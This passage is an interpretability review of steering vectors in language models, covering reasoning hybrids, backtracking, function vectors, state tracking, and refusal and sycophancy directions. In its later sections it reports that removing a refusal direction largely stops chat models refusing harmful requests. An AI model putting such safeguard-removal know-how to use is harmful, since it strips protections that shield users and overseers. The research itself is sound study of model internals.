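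One problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ if $ax^2 + bx + c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, and reached the correct answer, 17. Of the six categories that steered this response, the most prominent were calculation and problem decomposition, and none was about checking or backtracking.

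### How much of the gap the hybrid closes

The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The table shows results for six of the nine pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
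|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

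Across three sets of math problems, the four RL pairs recovered 76 percent of the gap on average, with steering on about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The four distilled pairs averaged about 8.5 percent. The paper reports 11 percent for them because its average leaves out one of the three sets. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. They acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured what distillation teaches.

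Recovery also differed between the easy and hard problems behind the 76 percent figure. The two larger RL pairs recovered about 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 49 to 60 percent on the two harder sets. In both pairs, RL had also improved accuracy more on the harder sets than on GSM8K, though only slightly in the 7B pair.

The researchers tested whether every part of the hybrid matters by replacing one part at a time with a random substitute in two RL pairs. The figures are averages over GSM8K and MATH500.

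| What they changed | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 77% for both |
| Random category | 20 to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

The vector, category and position all matter. But a random category still recovers about a quarter of the gap, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the right kind of step.

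The claim is narrower than in the October 2025 version of the paper, which reported recovering up to 91 percent of the gap and attributed this pattern to post-training in general. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, tried to reproduce the result for that version's smallest pair, which used a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The hybrid scored 15 to 19 points below the base model, compared with 3 points below in the original. However, the program Nasvytis used to extract the final number from each answer missed some correct ones, and the original had also reported no recovery for this pair. The attempt suggests that the method is fragile, but it doesn't test the claim about RL.

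### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't use

For Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, the hybrid recovered almost nothing. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in the same two models, and their results suggest why.

They had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the solutions backtracked. They then ran both models over the same text and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. This is usually near the start of the preceding sentence, so the activations should reflect what leads to backtracking rather than the word "Wait" itself. Subtracting the overall average gave one vector for each model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74.

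Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack at all. So the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking but doesn't backtrack in response. Distillation must have created the link between this representation and backtracking, or at least made it much stronger. It is as if the detectors in the toy network already raised the value $g$, but no neuron used $g$ until further training.

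This complicates the idea that a base model already knows how to backtrack and lacks only the decision to do it. If that were so, the vector should have triggered backtracking. But base models can correct themselves when the text prompts them to. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a base model with 32 billion parameters that gave a wrong answer to a programming question. Given that answer followed by "Wait,", the model wrote that it had probably made a mistake. Perhaps a base model can continue sensibly after "Wait" but lacks the link from an internal sign of trouble to that word. The two results come from different models, though, and nobody has tested both steps in the same one.

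The vector doesn't directly favor "wait" or "but", which suggests that it doesn't simply push the model to output those words and that later layers must convert it into backtracking. But Ward and colleagues also found that random noise made "Wait" somewhat more common, and that the direction was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack. They suggest the direction is one of several heuristics that together trigger backtracking.

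### Confidence as a possible control

A model that decides when to backtrack presumably needs to estimate whether its answer is right. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, looked for such an estimate in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In 84 to 89 percent of responses, these models considered only one answer but stated it five to nine times on average before stopping.

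After each statement of an answer, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a difference-of-means vector between high and low ratings. Adding this vector raised the stated confidence, as expected, and even without the confidence question it made the model less likely to continue with a word like "Wait". In Olmo 3 32B, adding one vector lowered the probability of such a word by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 points. Steering from the middle of a response onward shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens or lengthened it by about 2,500, with little effect on accuracy.

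The same edit changes the confidence rating in one context and the decision to continue in another, which is some evidence that the model stores a value that later computation uses in different ways. In the reverse experiment, a vector computed from the difference between final and earlier statements of an answer controlled backtracking equally well but barely changed the stated confidence, which strengthens this evidence. Still, confidence can't fully determine the decision, because without steering, the models' ratings correlated only weakly with whether they stopped (0.15 overall, where the maximum possible was about 0.59).

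Other work suggests that RL can improve the timing of backtracking. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that RL hardly changed the amount of backtracking in a model that could already reason, but shifted it toward problems the model could solve. Steering without regard to timing is less useful. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only modest gains from adding a self-criticism vector at every step, and warns that this can make a model revise correct work.

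### Do the vectors carry more than timing?

The hybrid is meant to take only the decisions from the reasoning model, but its vectors were trained on the reasoning model's text. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 5 to 15 vectors, added to a small share of tokens, can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but the reasoning model also chooses among them. Choosing one of 15 categories at 30 positions could convey more than 100 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The hybrid is unlikely to work this way, because the base model has no obvious means of decoding such a message. A more plausible problem is that the reasoning model has to recognize when the solution is complete in order to choose "Answer Declarations" at the right moment, and this may take much of the skill that the base model supposedly has.

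The vectors may also supply habits that a better prompt would have. The researchers gave the base model and the hybrid only the question, but also told the reasoning models to reason step by step. They chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering. But this probably widens the gap between the base and reasoning models, and the hybrid gets credit for closing the part that instructions alone could have closed.

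In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show how much a response's first word can matter. They used RL to train a single vector, which they added at every token rather than having a reasoning model choose when to add it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full RL training. It mainly made the response more likely to begin with "To". Starting the response with "To", without the vector, gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped much less.

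A vector added at the last layer can only act as an output push, because no later layers process it. It still changes the whole solution because the model generates the rest based on its first word, so a push at one token can act like a gate on everything that follows.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this more directly by borrowing words instead of adding vectors. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with RL. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' top choices differed, the RL model's token replaced its own. This happened at about 4 percent of tokens. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition, accuracy changed as follows:

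| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| RL model's choice where the models differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

A few borrowed words recover 90.5 percent of the gain, so a hybrid can succeed without vectors that activate particular reasoning mechanisms. The last row shows that inserting the right word at the wrong position does harm, which supports the emphasis on timing. The choice of word also matters, because the base model's own choices at the same positions achieve much less than the RL model's. When Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to the hardest problems, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2 percent changed a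 number. They propose a sharper test that would keep only the borrowed words that signal reflection and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

Some improvements from RL have little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a short period of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly strengthened SAE features for formatting. When answers counted only if they were in the required format, steering the original model with these features raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the RL model's 17.5 percent. Without that requirement, accuracy changed much less. This is less of a concern for the hybrid, because a language model graded its answers and agreed closely with human graders.

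### Models with more reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have repeated the vector experiment on models with far more RL than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The closest evidence comes from swapping words between a base model and its RL versions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba did this with Qwen2.5-32B and two RL versions of it. The table shows how many of the RL model's words the base model needed per response to match its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, and how many of the base model's words undid the RL model's gains.

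| RL version | Accuracy before and after RL | Swaps to match the RL model | Swaps to undo the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8% and 26% | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5%) |
| DAPO | 8% and 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |

The stronger model needs many more swaps, though they are still a small share of its text. But the two RL versions differ in method as well as strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more RL. Imitation training changed the model's word choices at many more positions than RL did, which fits the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found.

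Further training can improve more than presentation. When Du and colleagues ran RL for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30 to 41 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can combine simple steps into reasoning paths that the base model didn't have.

The main evidence against the idea that RL teaches new skills comes from giving the base model more attempts. With one attempt per problem, Zhang and colleagues' RL model was nearly twice as accurate as its base model, but with 256 attempts, each solved about 61 percent of the AIME problems at least once. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a small math model had solved only after RL and found that its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

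The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as a skill. A base model may be able to perform every step of a long solution but rarely choose them all in the right order. For such a model, learning when to take each step is the same as learning a new method, and a much larger achievement than learning when to refuse.

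## State tracking: does a steering vector write a state the model uses?

In a long solution, later steps have to use earlier intermediate results. To test for a state write, Shih and colleagues kept an edit fixed and changed the next operation. They ran this test on a small game whose rules they knew exactly, then examined whether a common kind of steering vector recreates a state that the model naturally uses.

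### A bit that depends on the order of moves

Each state in the game has a two-bit visible value, such as 11, and one hidden bit. Move Q flips the first visible bit and move T flips the second. Two other moves undo Q and T. Playing Q and then T leads to the same visible value as playing T and then Q, but to the opposite hidden bit. A model can therefore get the visible value by counting moves, but it has to track their order to get the hidden bit.

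The rules have two versions, called Q8 and D8. Playing T twice restores the whole state in D8, but in Q8 it restores the visible value and flips the hidden bit.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move before giving the final one. The hidden bit therefore appears in the text as a letter, P or R. They left this letter alone and changed only the activation at its position, in layer 12 of 28:

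$$h \rightarrow h + P(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the average activation for the actual state, and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the average for the state with the same visible value but the opposite hidden bit. $P$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies within a small set of directions associated with the hidden bit, so the edit is no larger than the typical difference between two real states.

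The model usually applied the next move to the edited bit. Its next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 91 percent in D8. Edits along the same number of unrelated directions did this only about 2 percent of the time, because the model kept following the real state. In Mistral-7B, the rates were 93 and 94 percent. A version of Qwen that trained on the same moves but wrote only final answers stayed at chance, so writing out the states during training seems to have made the stored bit usable.

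When the next move changed but the edit stayed the same, the model's prediction changed accordingly. The model gave the result of the actual move more often than that of the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

The edited activation could also have contained a precomputed next answer, since the prompt lists all the moves in advance. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from another game, where the bit had the desired value but the next move led to the opposite result. The model followed the current game's move 80 percent of the time in Q8 and 90 percent in D8.

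In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model wrote its own states instead, they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point (46 percent in Q8 and 77 percent in D8). In those runs, the final answer agreed with the edited bit 72 percent of the time in Q8 and 85 percent in D8. This is good evidence that the edit writes a state that later computation uses as an input, as with a square on Othello-GPT's board.

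The bit takes up one direction in Q8 and two in D8, out of 3,584 dimensions. In Q8, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22, from the current bit to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94 percent of the edit's effect. In D8, cutting the same connection removed 24 percent, and cutting it together with three others removed 69 percent. So a model can update a value stored along one or two directions either mostly through one connection or through several. Shih and colleagues studied attention connections and groups of fine-tuned weights, so we don't know whether individual neurons compute the update with heuristics.

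### Vectors that make a model perform a task

Function vectors seem to select what the model does, as a gate would, whereas the hidden bit is only content. They come from research on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "dog → perro, cat → gato, house →", the model continues with the Spanish word for "house".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the end of the prompt. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs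 on correct prompts:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\text{selected heads}} \text{mean output on the task}$$

Adding the vector made the models perform the task without any examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 6 to 58 percent in GPT-J and from 8 to 84 percent in Llama 2 70B. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J normally completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours".

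Pushing the output toward a few fixed words can't explain this, because every input has a different right answer. Pushing it toward a whole class of words might, if the rest of the model picks the right member of the class. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that favored the same top 100 words as the originals. For French translation, the substitute was 5 percent accurate, compared with 45 percent for the original. For capital cities, the figures were 58 and 83 percent. If the prompt already mentions a country, making capitals in general more likely may be most of what it takes to produce the right one.

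### Copying in the natural activation

If a function vector works by recreating the state that correct examples would have produced, then copying in the model's own activation from a correct prompt should also work, and the vector should still work when it is no larger than the change those examples cause. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions in two settings where function vectors had a strong effect: turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector added after layer 7, and translating English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, with it added after layer 8.

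For each of 64 new prompts per model, they made a correct version and one with shuffled answers. They ran the shuffled version, changed the activation at its last token, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they copied in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. This made the right answer about 82 times more likely relative to the wrong one in Qwen, and 14 times in Llama. They expressed every other edit's effect as a share of this reference:

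$$E = \frac{\text{average gain from the edit}}{\text{average gain from the reference}}$$

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at all later layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| This prompt's natural change, enlarged to the same size | 61% | −10% |
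| Another task's function vector, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. Neither the natural activation nor the vector at natural size had much effect at a single layer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these two settings, steering didn't work by restoring the activation that correct examples produce at that layer.

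### What the large vectors do

In Llama, only the vector for the right task helped, so the vector's size alone doesn't explain the effect. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well, so the effect isn't specific to the past tense. Since the prompts contained misleading examples, a vector might help just by making the model rely on them less. The two settings differ in task and steering strength as well as model, so the results don't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

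To test whether the vector carries a general instruction to answer correctly, the researchers had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels and switched which label was correct. Let $g_0$ be the change in preference for the first label over the second when the first is correct, and $g_1$ the same change when the second is correct. Then

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

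$S$ measures how far the effect follows the correct answer, and $T$ measures how far it stays with one label. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. $S$ was slightly negative in both models (−0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama), so steering worked somewhat against the correct label. This means the vector isn't a general signal for correctness. The test is weaker evidence about a narrower instruction such as "translate into Spanish", which wouldn't necessarily help a model choose between labels.

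Another experiment tested whether later layers convert the vector into a task state of their own. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping the changes that the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases, with seven vectors per model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until about layer 22 in Qwen or layer 18 in Llama. By then, unrelated directions of the same size could also affect the answer. The vector apparently has to remain present for most of the network. Zhong and Li's persona steering seems to need the added direction for fewer layers, since removing it a few layers later only partly reversed the effect.

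This dependence doesn't mean that the vector simply acts on the output directly. In a supplementary experiment, adding the vector after the final layer had almost no effect (−3 percent of the reference in Qwen and 6 percent in Llama), so when it is added earlier, the layers in between must do something with it. The researchers don't rely on this experiment because it narrowly missed one of its preset accuracy checks.

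They also built a function vector for the hidden bit in the Q8 game. Adding it produced the intended next state in 64 percent of cases, not far below the 80 percent from editing the bit directly. But the function vector edit was about twice as large as the direct edit, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay within the directions that store the bit. So the two edits change layer 12 quite differently but have similar effects on the output, although later layers may turn one change into the other.

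### The right layer for a transplant

The transplant may have failed largely because Shih and colleagues copied the natural activation too early. They copied it at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supply the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, so these heads had not yet written anything about the task to the last token. The activations for the two prompts would then differ little, so copying one would have little effect and the steering vector would look enormous by comparison. Consistent with this, Cheng, Cao and colleagues could transfer an arithmetic operation between word problems in Llama-3 8B by copying the activation later, at layer 14.

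An activation that a model produces itself can also be enough to select a task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a prompt with examples, then an irrelevant input, such as "Plum", and an arrow. They copied the activation at that final arrow into a prompt that contained only a new input and an arrow. Across 18 tasks and several models with up to 30 billion parameters, copying it at a well-chosen middle layer preserved 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models achieved with examples. Without the copied activation, the models achieved 10 to 20 percent of that accuracy.

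The prompts in this experiment had no examples that could interfere, whereas the shuffled examples remained available in the Qwen and Llama experiment. But Hendel and colleagues also copied an activation for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the activation came from a task that put them into "-ing" forms, the model produced "-ing" forms 95 percent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the copied activation's task 77 and 78 percent of the time. A single natural activation can therefore override the examples, much as the gating view predicts.

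This doesn't hold for every task or position. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a similar transplant worked for a knowledge task but left accuracy on a categorization task near chance. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective vectors came mainly from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

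Steering can also work with vectors closer to the natural size. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, subtracted the average activations on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with correct examples, then added the difference at 0.5 to 5 times its original size. The best settings produced the right past tense 82 to 98 percent of the time across six models, and the right Spanish word 83 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Spanish translation in that model had needed a vector 26 times the natural change. The comparison is inexact because adding examples to a prompt probably changes the activations more than correcting shuffled ones does, and because Nadaf's test prompts named the task, so the vector only had to reinforce an instruction already there.

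Even for tasks with over 90 percent accuracy, correct answers made up on average only about 0.3 to 3.5 percent of the 50 words each of these vectors favored most, depending on the model. This is further evidence that the vectors don't simply push the model toward particular output words, but it isn't evidence that they write a state other operations could use.

### Is a very large edit misleading?

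Activations in a given layer normally vary little in length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, beyond the first three layers, the standard deviation of the length is 2 to 8 percent of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 3 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. An edit that changes the length by a fifth would therefore produce an unusual length. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common edits push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden circuits that make an intervention seem to confirm the wrong explanation.

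Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognize the misleading cases. They gave four models artificial pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could produce the expected answer after an edit. On a task with "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far an edited activation was from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying which successful edits depended on the artificial pathways. An unnatural activation is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that an edit worked through the wrong mechanism.

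In the original models, Liu and Chen added natural average differences at up to five times their size. At most 0.2 percent of the successful edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because their test does not detect unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range, and five times the natural size is far below 26 or 77 times.

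### Natural size in refusal and sycophancy

Nobody appears to have run Shih and colleagues' full set of tests on refusal or sycophancy, and steering vectors for these behaviors vary greatly in size between studies. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at a single layer without scaling it, so refusal does not seem to need a vector dozens of times the natural size. But they computed the vector at one token position and added it at every position, so the full edit probably changes more than a harmful request would.

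On questions the model can't answer, Che and Li found that edits at natural strength had little effect when they used a single feature, but worked well in Llama when they used an average difference.

Researchers studying sycophancy usually choose the steering strength by testing what works. Baez and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths and kept those that changed the behavior without making more than 10 percent of replies unusable. Kelkar and colleagues multiplied vectors of length 1 by 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. Their comparison with random vectors of the same size shows whether the direction matters, but not whether the model ever reaches a similar state without steering. The size of the natural difference isn't a good guide to the best strength. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between it and how well steering worked.

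One method keeps a behavioral edit within the natural range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. When an activation's component along this direction falls below a typical value, the method raises it to that value, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The edit had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once. Similarly, in the experiments on Qwen and Llama, natural activations worked at all later layers together but not at a single layer. A plausible reason is that later layers keep recomputing the value from earlier tokens, which a one-layer edit at the last token doesn't change. Some steering vectors may need to be so large because they have to outweigh what the remaining layers add.

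## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The fourth column shows whether many components contribute to the value or direction that researchers edited, and the fifth shows whether many later components respond to it.

| Case | What the model computes | What researchers edited | Many parts feed it? | Many parts read it? | Reading the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
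| Arithmetic | A number | The stored sum or the operation | Yes, though few neurons in one layer write much of the sum | Probably, but untested | State write |
| Othello-GPT | Legal moves | A square of the internal board | Yes | Yes | State write |
| Unfamiliar names | A fact or an apology | "Known answer" features | Yes | Unclear | Gate on the decision to decline, then a push |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Whether to answer | The refusal direction | Yes | Unclear | Gate or push |
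| Refusal for different reasons | Whether to decline, and why | Many refusal vectors | Probably | Yes | Gate or indirect push |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, praise or a changed answer | Several unrelated vectors | Unclear | Unclear | None, and probably no single control |
| Reasoning | The next step of a solution | Vectors for kinds of step, and for confidence | Unclear | Unclear | Partly a gate, though a push on one word can do similar work |
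| State tracking | The state after a move | One hidden bit | Unclear | One connection in one game, several in the other | State write |

Only Othello-GPT provides good evidence for the full arrangement, in which many rules write a shared value and many others read it. In most of the other cases, researchers have traced only the writing or only the reading.

The full test requires a task with a known rule, and all three state writes come from such tasks. Refusal and sycophancy could hardly have passed it even if they do involve stored values. The last column therefore partly reflects which tests researchers could run. The original contrast between arithmetic and refusal may have a similar cause, because researchers used different methods to study and score the two.

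### One vector from several mechanisms

The difference-of-means method produces exactly one vector from any two groups of activations with different averages, so it can't show that a behavior has no direction or that it has several.

Suppose a model has four unconnected ways of refusing, each with its own direction. The directions are perpendicular, and the model refuses if its activation extends at least 1 along any of them. There are four equally common types of harmful prompt. Each type has a value of 4 along its own direction and 0 along the others, while harmless prompts have 0 along all four. The difference of means is then

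$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(4,0,0,0) + (0,4,0,0) + (0,0,4,0) + (0,0,0,4)\big] = (1,1,1,1)$$

Adding $r$ to a harmless prompt raises all four values to 1, so the model refuses. A researcher would have found a single vector that causes refusal in a model with no shared control.

Removing the direction would show the difference. Removing the component along $r$ turns $(4,0,0,0)$ into $(3,-1,-1,-1)$, and the model still refuses. In real chat models, removing the refusal direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, so their mechanisms can't be this separate. But adding and removing aren't entirely comparable. For example, Joad and colleagues added each vector at one layer but removed it at every layer.

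We can also check how well the individual examples agree with their average. In the invented model, each harmful prompt's difference from a harmless one has a cosine of only 0.5 with $r$. With a single shared control and no noise, the cosine would be 1.

### When steering fails

This agreement predicts whether steering works. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice questions on topics such as politics, ethics and the model's personality. For each behavior, they compared the model's preference for the answer that matched the behavior with and without steering.

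The average effect was positive, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of individual questions. That share ranged from 3 percent for the behavior steered most reliably to 50 percent for the one steered least reliably. Effects were larger and more reliable when the examples' differences pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behavior separated clearly along the vector.

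Later work points to the same cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures mainly to differences that vary in direction rather than size. If so, stronger steering won't fix them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures by their internal signs. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the kind of concept, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering vector. The paper explains this as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27 percent, the model was so sensitive to small changes that steering had no consistent effect.

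The recipe always yields a vector, but the vector doesn't always work. A vector that changes a behavior on nearly every prompt is some evidence that the prompts share a mechanism, or at least that their mechanisms respond to the same change. Refusal does well by this measure, but it is an unusually favorable case and probably became the standard example because its vector works so well. A list of published steering successes will overstate how many behaviors have a shared control.

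### Different vectors, similar scores

Even a reliable vector may not be the one the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Venkatesh and Kurapath, gives a short argument for this. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the output scores respond to small changes at one layer. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

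$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any nonzero multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ changes its direction but not its effect, so no measurement of the output can single out $v$. This argument is exact only for edits small enough that the scores change in proportion to them.

The paper's experiments are less convincing than its mathematics. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward traits such as formality and politeness, and scored the output with automatic classifiers. They compared the usual steering vector, a difference of means, with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores were similar. The test compares the vectors only with each other, so the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

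They also added a perpendicular vector of equal length to each steering vector, and again this barely affected the classifiers. But it changed the output scores by 85 to 105 percent as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and by 54 to 84 percent as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this change is smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random vector. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is an edit $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as adding the perpendicular one. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the first change to the second would therefore be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. Llama's lower ratios leave some room for the paper's interpretation.

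These experiments mainly show how much a coarse score can miss. The steered models produced noticeably different outputs, but a politeness classifier scored them nearly the same.

Conversely, features that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features in a Claude model that both respond to the word "green" and favor green-related words. When researchers asked for the color of grass and suppressed the first feature, the model answered "Red". Suppressing the second had no effect. The results differed because the first feature connected to later features for naming colors, while the second connected to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. When researchers asked for green's code instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

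The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to steer the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 when given what activates each feature and which words the feature makes more likely. Also giving it the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355. This modest gain suggests that researchers can learn something about a direction's role from the later features it connects to.

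### A fairer comparison of arithmetic and refusal

Nikankin and colleagues counted an arithmetic answer as correct only if it was exactly right. Choosing one of 1,000 possible numbers takes about 10 bits of information, whereas deciding whether to refuse takes one. A single direction can easily carry a yes-or-no decision, but it could carry a number only if later layers distinguished many values along it.

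The contrast between arithmetic and refusal might shrink if researchers scored arithmetic more coarsely and refusals more finely. If they scored arithmetic by whether the model replies with any number, one vector could probably switch that behavior on or off. When Joad and colleagues scored refusals by the stated reason, their 11 directions no longer looked interchangeable.

A fair comparison would use one model and one set of prompts, and score both whether the model answers and what it says. An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) comes close. The researchers wrote 129 factual questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48 percent, although the model still picked one of the two answers.

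The researchers traced much of this to attention. Harm-detecting features and a refusal feature together reduced certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Steering against that one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that a refusal signal can act as a gate. The replies contained no apology, so a push toward refusal words can't explain them, and the signal interfered with a step that the ordinary answer depends on. The evidence doesn't establish that the model withheld the answer strategically. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, so the model may have lost access to the right option. The steps here also consist of attending to an option already in the prompt, and nobody has shown that refusal suppresses neurons that calculate.

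Researchers could run that test with arithmetic. They could give a chat model subtractions, some set in harmful requests, and steer it toward and away from refusal at natural strength. They would record whether it answers, which number it gives, and how active the heuristic neurons for that problem are. The neurons' activity would help distinguish a gate from an output push. Removing equal numbers of neurons for the decision and for the calculation would also show whether one is more concentrated than the other.

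### Why training might build shared controls

Measurement explains part of the contrast, but some vectors work too reliably and specifically for it to explain all of it. Something about training would then have to produce shared controls.

One reason lies in how neurons work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. The input sets its strength, as a researcher does in steering. If many neurons write roughly the same direction $r$, so that $v_n \approx c_n r$, their contributions combine:

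$$\sum_n a_n(h)\, v_n \approx \Big(\sum_n a_n(h)\, c_n\Big)\, r$$

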